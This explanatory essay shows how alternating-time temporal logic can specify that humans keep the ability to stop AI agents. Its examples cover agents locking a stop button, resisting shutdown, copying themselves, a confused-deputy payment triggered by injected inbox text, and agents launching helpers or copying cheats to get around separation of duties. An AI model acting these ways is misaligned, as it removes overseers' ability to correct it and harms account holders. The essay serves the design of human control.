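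Now the company adds a fourth server at the end of the line. With only one closure left, H can stop the job only if it has no open neighbor. If the job starts on server 1, closing server 2 still isolates it. If it starts on server 2, the agent can answer every first closure by keeping the job next to an open server, so H can no longer guarantee a stop. The old strategy no longer even makes sense, since there is no middle server. But the company can check ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped on the new network without changing a letter of it. (With AG in front, the formula is false even for three servers, because H can waste a closure. Anyone who wants to forgive H's mistakes should check the formula at the start only.)

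A temporal requirement could still describe the strategy for three servers. A model checker for ATL will even produce that strategy as a table of states and moves, which an engineer could put in a manual and verify with CTL from then on. But the engineer couldn't write the table before knowing the network.

Stopping an agent may also take several people. If H controls an agent's servers and a colleague K controls its payment credentials, ⟨⟨H,K⟩⟩F stopped may be true when neither can manage it alone. A rule that any two of three operators can stop the system becomes

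⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F stopped.

An ATL requirement that a coalition can stop a system is convenient to write, but it assumes that the coalition has agreed on a joint strategy. Suppose a stop works only when both operators use the phone or both use the console. The formula is true, but two operators who can't reach each other may well choose differently, so they also need a procedure that specifies which one to use.

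ATL has a clearer advantage when the strategy is what the engineer is looking for. Suppose we add to the lockable button a controller C that can refuse the agent's requests, including the request to lock. The question is whether C can keep H in control:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped.

The model checker first finds the states where H can force a stop, which are all those where the button isn't locked. It then searches for a way for C to keep the system in those states, and finds that C can do so by refusing to lock the button while allowing everything else the agent requests. In a larger system, dangerous requests may have harmless names. For example, granting permission to edit a configuration file may have the same effect as locking the button.

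If no rule for C is good enough, somebody has to change the design. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) want to automate this step as well. An algorithm would take a model and a formula that is false in it, then change the model to make the formula true, ideally through a change small enough for a designer to understand. They propose this as a research agenda and don't yet have a general method.

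### What the law and Microsoft ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The part about interruption translates fairly directly:

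AG(running → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F(halted ∧ safe)).

Lawmakers wrote one rule for products that did not exist yet, so they could not say which procedure H should follow. The phrase "or a similar procedure" works like the "some strategy" in ⟨⟨H⟩⟩. But a manufacturer has to provide a particular procedure, and for that product the two CTL formulas with a named button are enough if "halted ∧ safe" replaces "stopped". Reaching a safe state is the hard part for an agent. Cutting the power halfway through a series of bank transfers is quick but may leave one account short and another not yet paid. The right way to halt then depends on how far the agent has got, and an engineer may need to compute it.

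According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the obligations for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are high-risk only if they belong to certain regulated products or to one of eight listed areas of use. The purchasing agents in the payment example would probably not be high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to run largely without human involvement. An operator may have the ability the formula describes but not be watching when they need to use it.

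Microsoft's own rules are about the model's conduct. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft from September 2026, intended for models from 2027 onward, as Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It bars the models from resisting shutdown, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The obvious translation is in LTL:

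G(request → F stopped) ∧ G ¬resist.

This requirement concerns what the model does, so it can be stated without ATL. It is the only protection in the design where the agent sees each press and decides whether to stop, because H cannot force a stop there and must rely on the agent to comply.

The difficulty is in the label "resist", because somebody has to decide which actions count. Copying itself to another machine after a shutdown request clearly does, but what about changing the permissions on a server a week earlier, for what looks like a good reason? ATL offers a definition. A step removes control if H can force a stop before it and cannot afterward. The requirement that no step do this is

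AG(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped → AX ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped).

If H can force a stop at the start, this condition is equivalent to AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped. Locking the stop button violates it whether or not H has asked for a stop. A full version of the rule would need both the LTL duty to comply and the ATL condition that nobody removes the means of enforcing that duty. The ATL condition does not determine who is to blame if H loses the ability to force a stop, since H may also have caused the loss.

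Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that an authorized person should always be able to pause an AI model or shut it down in the middle of a task. His essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), treats models like insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) identifies seven rules for companies in the essay, including this emergency brake. The demand for a brake is closer to ATL. EF is the wrong operator because Nadella tells companies to assume from the start that the model is compromised, so the ability to stop it must not depend on anything the model does.

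The words "an authorized person" are ambiguous, though. With two authorized people, h₁ and h₂, they could mean any of the following in every state where the model is working:

- ⟨⟨h₁⟩⟩F paused ∧ ⟨⟨h₂⟩⟩F paused: each of them can pause it alone.
- ⟨⟨h₁⟩⟩F paused ∨ ⟨⟨h₂⟩⟩F paused: at least one of them can, though perhaps not the same one at different times.
- ⟨⟨h₁,h₂⟩⟩F paused: they can do it together.

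Each version implies the next. A company where only the person on shift has access meets the middle version but not the strictest one, and if that person is ill, nobody else can pause the model. Nadella probably means the strictest version, in which each person can pause the model alone. Another problem is that "F paused" is true even if the model resumes one round later. The formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G paused fixes this by requiring that h can bring about a pause and then maintain it for as long as h likes.

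Nadella also says how to build the brake, and this makes ATL less necessary. The controls must sit outside the model, where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them. For such a brake we can write

AG(working → EX h:brake) ∧ AG(h:brake → AX paused),

and checking this takes little more than a model of the brake, because the result of pulling it does not depend on what the AI model is doing. So the demand is an ability requirement in its general form, and Nadella's engineering advice turns it into an ordinary temporal one. Most well-designed stop controls are probably like this.

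### Finishing a trade with an unreliable partner

Finishing something can be harder than stopping it, because it often needs a partner. An atomic swap is a smart contract (a program that holds assets and hands them over by fixed rules) through which two parties trade without trusting each other. In an example that Galimullin and colleagues adapt from earlier work, Anna has asset a and Brita has asset b. Let "both" be true when both assets are in the contract, and "swapped" when Anna has b and Brita has a. The published formula is then

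⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩G(both → F swapped).

Galimullin and colleagues read the formula as meaning that Anna can ensure that the deposits always lead to a swap, whatever Brita does. But "both" includes Anna's own deposit, so if she never deposits anything, "both" is never true and the implication always holds. The formula is therefore true at the start of any contract that lets Anna stay out, even one that would give Brita everything.

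Once both assets are in the contract, Anna no longer has this option, and the formula becomes very hard to satisfy. Suppose each party has to collect the other's asset, and Brita does nothing. Anna collects b, but Brita never collects a, so "swapped" never becomes true. The formula is therefore false, even though Anna has received what she was due.

It helps to put "all runs" first and ask about Anna's ability afterward, as in the stop-button requirement. We can also ask for less than a swap, namely that Anna never loses a deposit without getting something for it:

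AG(both → ⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩F swapped)

AG(Anna has deposited → ⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩F(Anna has a ∨ Anna has b))

The table evaluates the formulas at the start for four contracts. In all of them, Anna can withdraw the deposit until Brita makes one.

| Contract, once both assets are in | Published formula | Anna can complete the swap | Anna can get a or b |
|---|---|---|---|
| It swaps them automatically | true | true | true |
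| Each party must collect | true | false | true |
| It swaps them unless someone rejects, which returns both | true | false | true |
| Brita can take both | true | false | false |

Galimullin and colleagues give the option to reject as an example of an update that destroys an ability, and conclude that the published formula becomes false. It is false after both deposits, but it stays true at the start because Anna can still decline to deposit. Brita's new move takes away Anna's power to complete the swap, but Anna gets her deposit, a, back, so most people would accept the update.

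The last column gives the protection Anna needs, but it is not a full specification, because a contract that returned every deposit would satisfy it. The company should add EF swapped, which says that the two can complete the trade if they cooperate. The weak CTL formula is right here because neither party should be able to force a trade on the other.

For a known contract, temporal logic can handle Anna's protection too, because the instructions give the strategy, which is to withdraw if Brita doesn't deposit and collect if Brita does. An AI agent that buys from many sellers may face contracts whose instructions are missing or misleading. Before it deposits anything, it needs to know whether some strategy will get it either its money back or the goods, which an ATL model checker can determine. Brita needs the same protection, and a fair exchange also requires that neither party can end up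 with both assets.

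## Requirements that no group can force an outcome

One inability requirement is that neither Anna nor Brita can force an outcome in which she holds both assets. With two traders, this takes only two formulas, ¬⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩F(Anna has a ∧ Anna has b) and the same formula for Brita. With more traders, any of them might work together, so the requirement has to cover groups as well as individuals.

### Counting the groups

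Suppose ten agents share a company's bank account, and the company wants no group of fewer than three to be able to move funds. Accountants know this kind of rule as separation of duties: they split a sensitive task among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. In ATL, the rule for groups of fewer than k agents is a long conjunction:

⋀ ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F transfer, with one part for each group C of fewer than k agents.

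For ten agents and k = 3, the groups are the 45 pairs, the ten single agents and the empty group. Checking the pairs is enough, because a larger group can do whatever a smaller one can. If agent 1 has a strategy that leads to a transfer whatever the other nine do, then agents 1 and 2 also have one, in which agent 1 follows the same strategy and agent 2 does anything. So if no pair can force a transfer, no single agent can either. In general, only the groups of exactly k − 1 agents need checking, and there are n!/((k − 1)!(n − k + 1)!) of them.

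A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, which is a manageable number to check, but about 75 million groups of five. Grouping agents by role can reduce the number of checks. In a ten-agent system with four buyers, three auditors and three cashiers, there are only six kinds of pair to check if the model treats all agents in a role alike.

A system in which funds never move would pass this test, so the company should also require that groups of three can make a transfer. For abilities, only the smallest groups need checking, since whatever three agents can do, four can do too. The company should check the inability formula only at the start, without AG in front, because once two agents have properly signed for a payment, a third can complete it alone, as intended.

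### Signatures and vetoes

A design can satisfy the coalition rule for a poor reason. Compare two ways of protecting the account:

- With signatures, funds move once three different agents have signed for the transfer.
- With vetoes, any agent can order a transfer, which goes through unless another agent blocks it in the same round.

No pair of agents can force a transfer in either design. With signatures, the other eight can decline to sign, and with vetoes, any one of them can block every order. The veto design is safer by this measure, because even nine agents cannot force a transfer if the tenth vetoes it, whereas any three can force one with signatures. In practice, however, a single agent could empty the veto account when no other agent is watching.

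The trouble is that ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩ credits everyone outside C with the best possible resistance. A temporal rule doesn't:

AG(transfer → approved)

Here "approved" means that at least three different agents have signed. The rule is true with signatures and false with vetoes.

It is also stronger than the coalition rule if the agents control their own signatures. For any pair, if the other eight never sign, there are at most two signatures, so the transfer is never approved and, by the rule, never happens. The eight can therefore prevent a transfer, and by the chain from AG ¬bad to EG ¬bad, the pair cannot force one.

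This argument depends on the assumptions that the system records every signature, that nobody can sign for someone else, and that every agent is free not to sign. If they hold, the temporal rule is the better requirement, because one CTL formula replaces 45 ATL formulas and a monitor can enforce it by refusing any transfer that lacks three signatures.

ATL is still useful for testing those assumptions. The company can model the signing process in detail and check ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F approved for every pair C. If one agent can reset another's signing key, the model checker will find a pair that can produce three signatures.

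For designs like the vetoes, the engineer can also repair the coalition rule by deleting, for each pair, every move of the other eight agents except "wait". Only the pair then has choices, so a CTL model checker can check EF transfer instead.

Both rules depend on what counts as a separate agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent without a permission configures and launches another agent to take the forbidden action for it. Similarly, an agent that can launch two helpers and have them sign can get a transfer approved without accomplices. AG(transfer → approved) is true in such a system, and so is ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F transfer if the model treats the helpers as players who might refuse. The model should instead give control of the helpers' moves to the agent that launched them. It is also unclear whether copies of one AI model should count as separate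 agents.

### Escalation through delegation

An agent that lacks a permission may also act through another agent that has it. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes an agent that cannot use a sensitive tool and therefore delegates an innocent-sounding task to another agent that can.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a path of this kind. A user asks an orchestrating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. Security engineers call the finance agent a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its authority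 for them.

Let R be the orchestrator, which should only read, and S the finance agent, which can spend. In design X, the payment service checks only S's credential. In design Y, it also requires a grant for each payment, which only the human H can issue.

| Requirement | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩F paid, if S may refuse requests | true | true |
| ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩F paid, if S obeys every request | false | true |
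| ¬⟨⟨R,S⟩⟩F paid | false | true |
| AG(paid → S's credential is valid) | true | true |
| AG(paid → H has granted the payment) | false | true |

Two of the five requirements fail to detect the fault in design X, and one of those two is the most obvious ATL formula. R cannot force a payment if S might refuse, but S has no reason to refuse. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, developers generally don't train language models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so the second row is closer to the truth than the first.

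The formula in the third row doesn't require predicting S's behavior. R and S can achieve as a group anything R can achieve with an obedient S, so the formula covers the confused deputy even though S isn't conspiring with anyone. But it is too strict if S must be able to make other payments on its own authority.

The temporal rule that fails to detect the fault is also a natural one to write. One of the safety rules Allegrini and colleagues propose has the form AG(invoke → validated), which means that the system calls an agent or tool only after validating it. A confused deputy passes validation because it is a legitimate agent with a legitimate credential.

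The last row is the one to use, but it requires the system to track on whose behalf S is acting. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy as a case where the agent has permission to access a resource but the user who set the task does not. A monitor can check this on a single run if every request includes the user's identity.

That information can get lost when one agent hands a task to another, and *EAIR* (2026) tests for this. In the test, an assistant that can see only a public directory has to ask for help from a specialist that can read the full record. The employee who started the task never asks for private data and is entitled only to the public fields. The private fields contain unique marker strings, so the testers can see whether the specialist discloses private data.

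*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes that every agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a human grant, which would make the chain of authority hard to forge. With such a chain, the temporal formula AG(paid → H has granted the payment) needs no reasoning about coalitions.

Sometimes every step is permitted and only the combination does harm. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records. The system in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) checks each request against everything the agents have done earlier in the session, and enforces the decision outside the model. This too is a rule on runs. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of requests on an otherwise idle machine. However, on 949 pairs of tasks and hostile instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, the agents' success at useful work fell by 8.6 percentage points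 in one setting and 13.9 in the other. So a temporal rule may be quick to check but still make agents less useful, because it blocks some legitimate work.

### When both outcomes are acceptable

In all these examples the harm is an event, such as an unapproved payment. Contract signing is the standard security problem in which the harm is a power someone holds.

When people sign a contract over a network, nobody wants to sign first, because the others could keep the signature and send nothing back. In an *optimistic* protocol, the signers exchange promises and then signatures, and they contact a trusted party T only if something goes wrong. T can then abort the contract or complete it by converting the promises into signatures.

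Suppose Alice wants to sell a house to Charlie and starts a contract with Bob only to push up Charlie's offer. She can use Bob as leverage if she can prove to Charlie that Bob is taking part while she can still choose whether to complete or abort the contract. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie's *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* calls a protocol *abuse-free* if no party can ever prove to an outsider that it has this choice.

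No bad outcome is involved. If the contract goes through, both parties have it, and if Alice aborts, neither does. The harm is that both options are open to Alice at once, so the formula has to mention two abilities in the same state. The University of Texas at Austin's *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version for two parties:

¬⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F(proof ∧ ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F signed ∧ ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F(aborted ∧ ¬⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F released))

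Here "proof" means that Alice can convince Charlie, "signed" that Alice has Bob's signature, and "released" that Bob has Alice's. The formula means that Alice cannot reach a state where she has the proof and both options.

*Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (Kremer and Raskin, 2002) used ATL to check two protocols. It found the existing definition of abuse-freeness ambiguous and proposed a stronger one. *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* (Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov, 2005) explains that, under the stronger definition, dishonest signers must no longer be able to make the contract fail once they can prove that the honest signer has started.

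### Fairness as a rule on runs

Chadha and colleagues went on to protocols with more than two signers, using an ATL model checker called Mocha. They began with fairness, which also looks like a requirement about strategies. For signer i, let "released" mean that someone else has i's signature, "obtained" that i has everyone else's, and "stopped" that i has left the protocol. They compare four versions:

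| Version | Formula |
|---|---|
| Strong | AG(released → AF obtained) |
| Strategic | AG(released → ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F obtained) |
| Weak | AG(released → EF obtained) |
| Invariant | AG(stopped → (released → obtained)) |

Each version implies the next. The last is an ordinary safety property, and on its own it is too weak. Suppose i sends a signature, the other signer keeps it and never replies, and i may stop only after receiving a reply. Then i never stops, so the invariant holds even though i has given a signature and received none.

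But if the protocol is also *timely*, meaning that in every state i has a strategy for stopping (AG ⟨⟨i⟩⟩F stopped), the strategic version and the invariant are equivalent. If someone has i's signature, i can follow that strategy, and the invariant guarantees that i has the full contract when it stops. With this one ability requirement, fairness can be stated as a rule on runs. Mocha could check the invariant more efficiently and, when it failed, print the run that violated it.

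Both protocols were timely. The protocol by Baum-Waidner and Waidner showed no unfairness with two to five signers. The protocol by Garay and MacKenzie, which researchers had believed secure since its publication in 1999, was fair with three signers but not with four. Chadha and colleagues found one attack by hand, through an error in the original proof, and Mocha found seven more.

The attacks exploit T's power to reverse an earlier decision to abort. One dishonest signer gets T to abort at the start but continues with the protocol. A second asks T to complete the contract. T refuses, but the request changes T's records so that T also refuses the honest signer's later request for help. The third dishonest signer then asks, and T reverses the abort and hands over the contract with the honest signer's signature.

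The size of the group matters, as it did for the bank account. With four signers, Chadha and colleagues found no attack by one dishonest signer. Two dishonest signers could cheat one honest signer for the benefit of the other, without obtaining the full contract themselves. Three could cheat the remaining signer and obtain the contract.

### The abuse that the first formula missed

The three-signer version of Garay and MacKenzie's protocol was fair but not abuse-free. When T refused a request, its signed reply listed the signers it had already turned away. Signers 1 and 2 could obtain a reply that T would send only after seeing a promise from signer 3. They could show this reply to an outsider to prove that signer 3 was taking part, and then choose whether to complete the contract.

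The requirement that this should never happen is

¬EF(proof ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬obtained ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G(stopped → both have 3's signature)),

where "obtained" and "stopped" refer to signer 3. Mocha reported that this formula was true, so the flaw did not show up. An honest signer 3 may contact T at any moment, and by doing so quickly enough can keep signers 1 and 2 from completing the contract. As with the vetoes, the formula assumed perfect resistance. Real signers usually wait a while before they involve T.

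Chadha and colleagues therefore added a player that decides how long signer 3 waits, and put it in the coalition with signers 1 and 2. The formula then failed, as it should. They also found the flaw when they replaced the last ability with the mere possibility that signers 1 and 2 get the signature, and when they used Kremer and Raskin's stronger definition.

Their repair was to leave the list out of T's reply. This removes the proof but not the choice, so a temporal rule could express the repair's purpose by requiring that there be no proof of anyone's participation until the contract is complete. That rule is stronger than abuse-freeness, and a protocol that can satisfy it doesn't need the ATL formula. ATL is needed for protocols where some proof leaks out and the requirement depends on what its holder can still do.

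Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later used Mocha to check contract-signing protocols. They found no flaw in one by Mukhamedov and Ryan with up to five signers, but in *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols with Minimal Messages* they report an attack on the fairness of another published protocol with three signers, and a general attack on abuse-freeness. Bellomarini, Favorito and Galano have since applied ATL\* to Bitcoin contracts in *Strategic Reasoning for BitML Smart Contracts*.

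### Votes that nobody can prove

Someone who buys or extorts votes needs evidence of how people voted. *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability* (Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, 2016) translates nine informal definitions of protection against vote buying and extortion into ATL\*. It adds an operator K_c, where K_c φ means that the coercer c knows φ. The paper does not check any voting protocol.

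A voting system is *receipt-free* if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. For each voter v and candidate i, this becomes

¬⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(voted(v,i) ∧ K_c voted(v,i)).

The corresponding rule on runs, that the coercer never learns how anyone voted, would be too strict for any election that publishes its totals. If everyone votes for the same candidate, the totals reveal every vote, and no protocol can prevent that. The inability formula has the right strength here because v cannot produce a unanimous vote alone when there are other independent voters.

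Some definitions assume that the voter cooperates with the coercer, so their formulas use ⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩ instead of ⟨⟨v⟩⟩. Two definitions of receipt-freeness and one of coercion resistance translate to the same formula, although they are worded differently.

A stricter idea of *coercion resistance* is that voters can disobey without the coercer finding out. For any two different candidates i and j, the formula is

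⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(voted(v,i) ∧ G ¬K_c ¬voted(v,j)).

This means that v can vote for i so that the coercer, who demanded a vote for j, can never rule out that v obeyed. The requirement that the coercer be powerless is thus expressed as an ability of the voter. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small voting system in which a voter can vote as instructed, share the receipt with the coercer and then change the vote. This works as long as the coercer doesn't notice the second vote.

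When agents have limited knowledge, checking only the largest groups is also not enough. In the definition that Tabatabaei and colleagues use, a group can force an outcome only if it has a strategy that works in every state that any member considers possible. Suppose agent 1 can see that there is money in the account and agent 2 can't. Agent 1 can force a transfer alone, but agents 1 and 2 together cannot, because agent 2 considers it possible that the account is empty. Under this definition the company must check the ten single agents as well as the 45 pairs, unless it cautiously assumes that every agent sees everything.

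### AI modules that share what they learn

*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) was an early attempt to apply such formulas to AI systems. In social explainable AI, each person has an AI module that learns from that person's data and exchanges results with other people's modules.

In their model, each module gathers data, trains a local model and passes it around a ring. Too little data leaves the local model incomplete, and too much leads to overtraining. A module that accepts its neighbor's model ends up with the higher of the two models' quality levels. One kind of intruder sits between the modules and can intercept a local model and pass it to another module. The other kind is an infected module that does no learning and can lie about the quality of the model it shares.

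Kurpiewski and colleagues checked two formulas about the intruder I, where a model is "poor" if its quality is at most some level k:

- ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → every module's model is poor) was false in every case.
- ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → at least one module's model is poor) was true in every case.

So the intruder can make sure that somebody is left with a poor model, but not that everyone is. This does not mean that the others can prevent all the models from being poor. Nor does it mean that a good model appears on every run, since the honest modules in this study are free to skip training altogether. Kurpiewski and colleagues' conclusion that the design guarantees at least one good model therefore doesn't follow.

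The study also indicates how large a system could be checked in 2023. With the lying module, a system of two agents had 886 states, and one of five had about 94 million states and 624 million transitions. Checking one formula on the largest system took about seven hours on a server with 991 gigabytes of memory, and a system of six agents exceeded the eight-hour limit. Galimullin and colleagues list other applications of strategy logics, including autonomous submarines, vehicles and manufacturing robots.

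### Harm without a plan

A coalition formula describes what a group could achieve with a joint strategy. Agents can also do harm together without a joint strategy, for example if each tends to copy a cheat that a teammate got away with.

Suppose the company can tolerate one or two agents cheating on a task but not three. No pair can force three agents to cheat, because the other eight could all stay honest, so the coalition rule is satisfied. But if one agent cheats successfully in front of two teammates, and each independently follows suit with probability 0.9, all three will have cheated with probability 0.81. Seeing the first agent cheat changes how likely the teammates are to cheat without changing what they are able to do, and ATL formulas don't express likelihood.

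The repair for the confused deputy also works here. If the model makes agents copy any cheat they see succeed, a single agent can force three cheats, and the coalition formula fails, as it should. But the engineer has to know about the copying before building the model.

The temporal rule AG ¬cheat requires no such knowledge. The first cheat violates it, whoever is responsible and whether or not other agents copy it, so a monitor can report it before the behavior spreads. The monitor must be able to recognize cheating, which may be the hardest part. If agents also copy failed attempts, a rule that only forbids accepting a cheat is too weak, and the monitor must also hide the attempt from other agents.

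## What players can see, and what checking costs

An agent can act only on what it sees, which is why hiding a cheat from the other agents works. But standard ATL lets strategies depend on the exact state of the system, as if every player saw everything, and that can make a useless stop control look reliable.

### Two buttons

Suppose a machine has two stop buttons, left and right. A technician connects one of them, and the human H cannot see which. H then presses a button. The machine stops if that button is connected; otherwise a lock disables both buttons and the machine runs forever. The model has five states: "start", where the technician chooses, "left works", "right works", "stopped" and "stuck".

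In standard ATL, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped is true at "left works", because H can press left, and at "right works", because H can press right. It is also true at "start", because pressing whichever button works is a winning strategy. But H cannot follow that strategy, because H cannot see which button works.

A *uniform strategy* picks the same move in all situations that its player cannot tell apart. To define it, we add to the game structure a relation for each player, linking states that look the same to them. The player must have the same moves available in linked states, or they could tell the states apart by their moves. Under a uniform strategy, H must press left in both states or right in both. Either choice fails if the technician connected the other button, so no uniform strategy guarantees a stop from "start".

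An engineer who followed Lamport's advice to name the button would have caught this fault using plain CTL, although standard ATL misses it. The formula AG(H:left → AF stopped) is false because of "right works", and the same formula for the right button is false because of "left works".

### Memory, and two readings of "can"

Now the technician adds a lamp. For one round, before the buttons become active, it shows H which button works, and then it goes out. Whether H can stop the machine depends on H's memory. A *memoryless* uniform strategy picks a move only from what H sees at that moment. Once the lamp is out, the two cases look alike, so the strategy prescribes the same move in both. A uniform strategy with *perfect recall* picks a move from everything H has seen so far, so it can prescribe the button that the lamp showed. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, by Bulling, Jamroga and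 Popovici, makes the same point with a shell game in which the guesser sees where the ball goes before the shells close. Memory makes a difference for players with a limited view, although it makes none in standard ATL.

*Objective* ability requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual state, even if the player has no reason to choose it. *Subjective* ability requires a single uniform strategy that works from every state the player considers possible. At "left works" without the lamp, "always press left" is uniform and happens to succeed, so H has the objective ability but not the subjective one. H knows that some strategy would work, but not which one. Bulling and colleagues consider the subjective notion closest to everyday usage, especially for people, and it is surely the one that matters for a stop button.

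The two readings agree at "start" because H cannot confuse that state with any other. But safety requirements usually concern later states too. An example is AG(armed → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped), where "armed" labels the states in which the buttons are active. Under the usual subjective definition, the inner ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ starts a new game in the current state, and H forgets everything the lamp showed. Bulling and colleagues fix this by evaluating formulas at whole histories instead of single states. The table gives the truth value of the requirement at "start" for a player with perfect recall.

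| Reading of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ | Without the lamp | With the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ATL | true | true |
| Objective | true | true |
| Subjective, from the current state | false | false |
| Subjective, from the whole history | false | true |

Only the last row matches what H can do. But Bulling and colleagues find that this reading makes model checking harder in the cases where an algorithm exists at all.

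"Considers possible" has more than one meaning for a group. Under the usual definition, which the bank-account example followed, a group considers a state possible if any member does. Another definition counts a state as possible only if no member can rule it out, as though the members had pooled their knowledge before starting. A larger group then starts with fewer doubts and can do whatever a smaller one can, so it is again enough for the company to check only the largest groups.

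### Which errors are safe

Every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the standard sense. If a coalition can force an outcome with a uniform strategy, standard ATL agrees that it can, but the two-button machine shows that the converse fails. Perfect information therefore overstates ability, and whether that is dangerous depends on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Standard ATL reports it satisfied | Standard ATL reports it violated |
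|---|---|---|
| Ability, such as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped | H may still be unable to do it | H is unable to do it |
| Inability, such as ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid | P and Q are unable to do it | possibly a false alarm |

Standard ATL assumes that agents see everything. If such agents cannot force a payment through, neither can agents that see less. Standard ATL is therefore cautious for requirements that agents be unable to do something, and a company that doesn't know what its agents can observe has good reason to use it for these. It is unsafe for requirements that agents be able to do something, because agents that see less may lack that ability.

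Assuming that players have no memory errs in the other direction, because it may underestimate their abilities. If H can guarantee an outcome with a memoryless uniform strategy, H really can guarantee it, but a finding that an agent cannot guarantee an outcome may no longer hold once the agent starts keeping notes.

Because of this caution, standard ATL does not count secrets as protection. Suppose an agent gets one attempt to enter a four-digit code. For each code there is a move that enters it, so in standard ATL the agent can always log in, and making the code longer does not help. The formula ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F admitted is false for every system that relies on a secret. A specification that counts passwords or keys as protection has to use uniform strategies.

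The table applies to formulas with a single coalition operator. It also extends to nested formulas where all the operators count in the same direction, such as AG ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F bad. It breaks down when one coalition's ability concerns another's inability. To express that a voter v can always escape a coercer c, Bulling and colleagues write

⟨⟨v⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩G(end → (punished ↔ ¬voted₁)),

which means that v can always keep c from having a strategy that punishes v exactly when v fails to vote for candidate 1. Perfect information flatters both players. It makes the voter too strong, which favors the formula, and the coercer too strong, which counts against it. The verdict then tells us nothing either way about real players.

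### Probabilistic ATL

As in the inspection game, a verdict that agents "cannot" do something means only that they have no strategy that guarantees success. No uniform strategy is guaranteed to get past even a one-digit code, but a random guess will get past it one time in ten.

In probabilistic ATL (PATL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥p ψ means that A has a strategy, possibly a random one, that makes ψ true with probability at least p whatever the other players do. On the two-button machine without the lamp, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≥0.5 F stopped is true at "start", because H can choose a button by tossing a coin. An inability requirement for the agents might be ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩≥0.01 F paid.

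The system itself can also behave randomly. In an example from *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026), two companies share a river whose water quality is low, normal or high. In each round, each company either treats its wastewater or dumps it. The quality rises a level if both treat it and falls a level if both dump it. If only one treats it, normal quality rises or falls with equal probability, high quality falls with probability 1/4, and low quality rises with probability 1/4.

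Suppose one company always treats its water and the other always dumps. A river of normal quality then becomes high quality in the first round with probability 1/2 and low quality otherwise. From low quality it eventually returns to normal and can improve again, so it reaches high quality with probability 1. In standard ATL, the first company would still be unable to guarantee this, because an endless run of bad luck is possible. But once the quality is high, it stays high for ten rounds with probability 0.75¹⁰, about 6%, and forever with probability 0.

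Engineers usually estimate such probabilities from data, so Berthon and colleagues require a strategy to work for every system whose transition probabilities lie within some ε of the estimates. They also limit memory to a fixed number of memory states instead of the last few observations. This is useful because H can remember the lamp indefinitely with two memory states, but would forget it after ten rounds if it kept only a record of the last ten.

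### Searching for a uniform strategy

The algorithm for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F does not work for uniform strategies because it chooses a move for each state separately, without requiring the same move in states that look alike. On the two-button machine, it begins with Z = {stopped}, adds "left works" because of the left button and "right works" because of the right one, and then adds "start".

The obvious repair is to let each step use only moves that work in all the look-alike states, but this can credit players with abilities they lack and miss abilities they have, as *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) shows.

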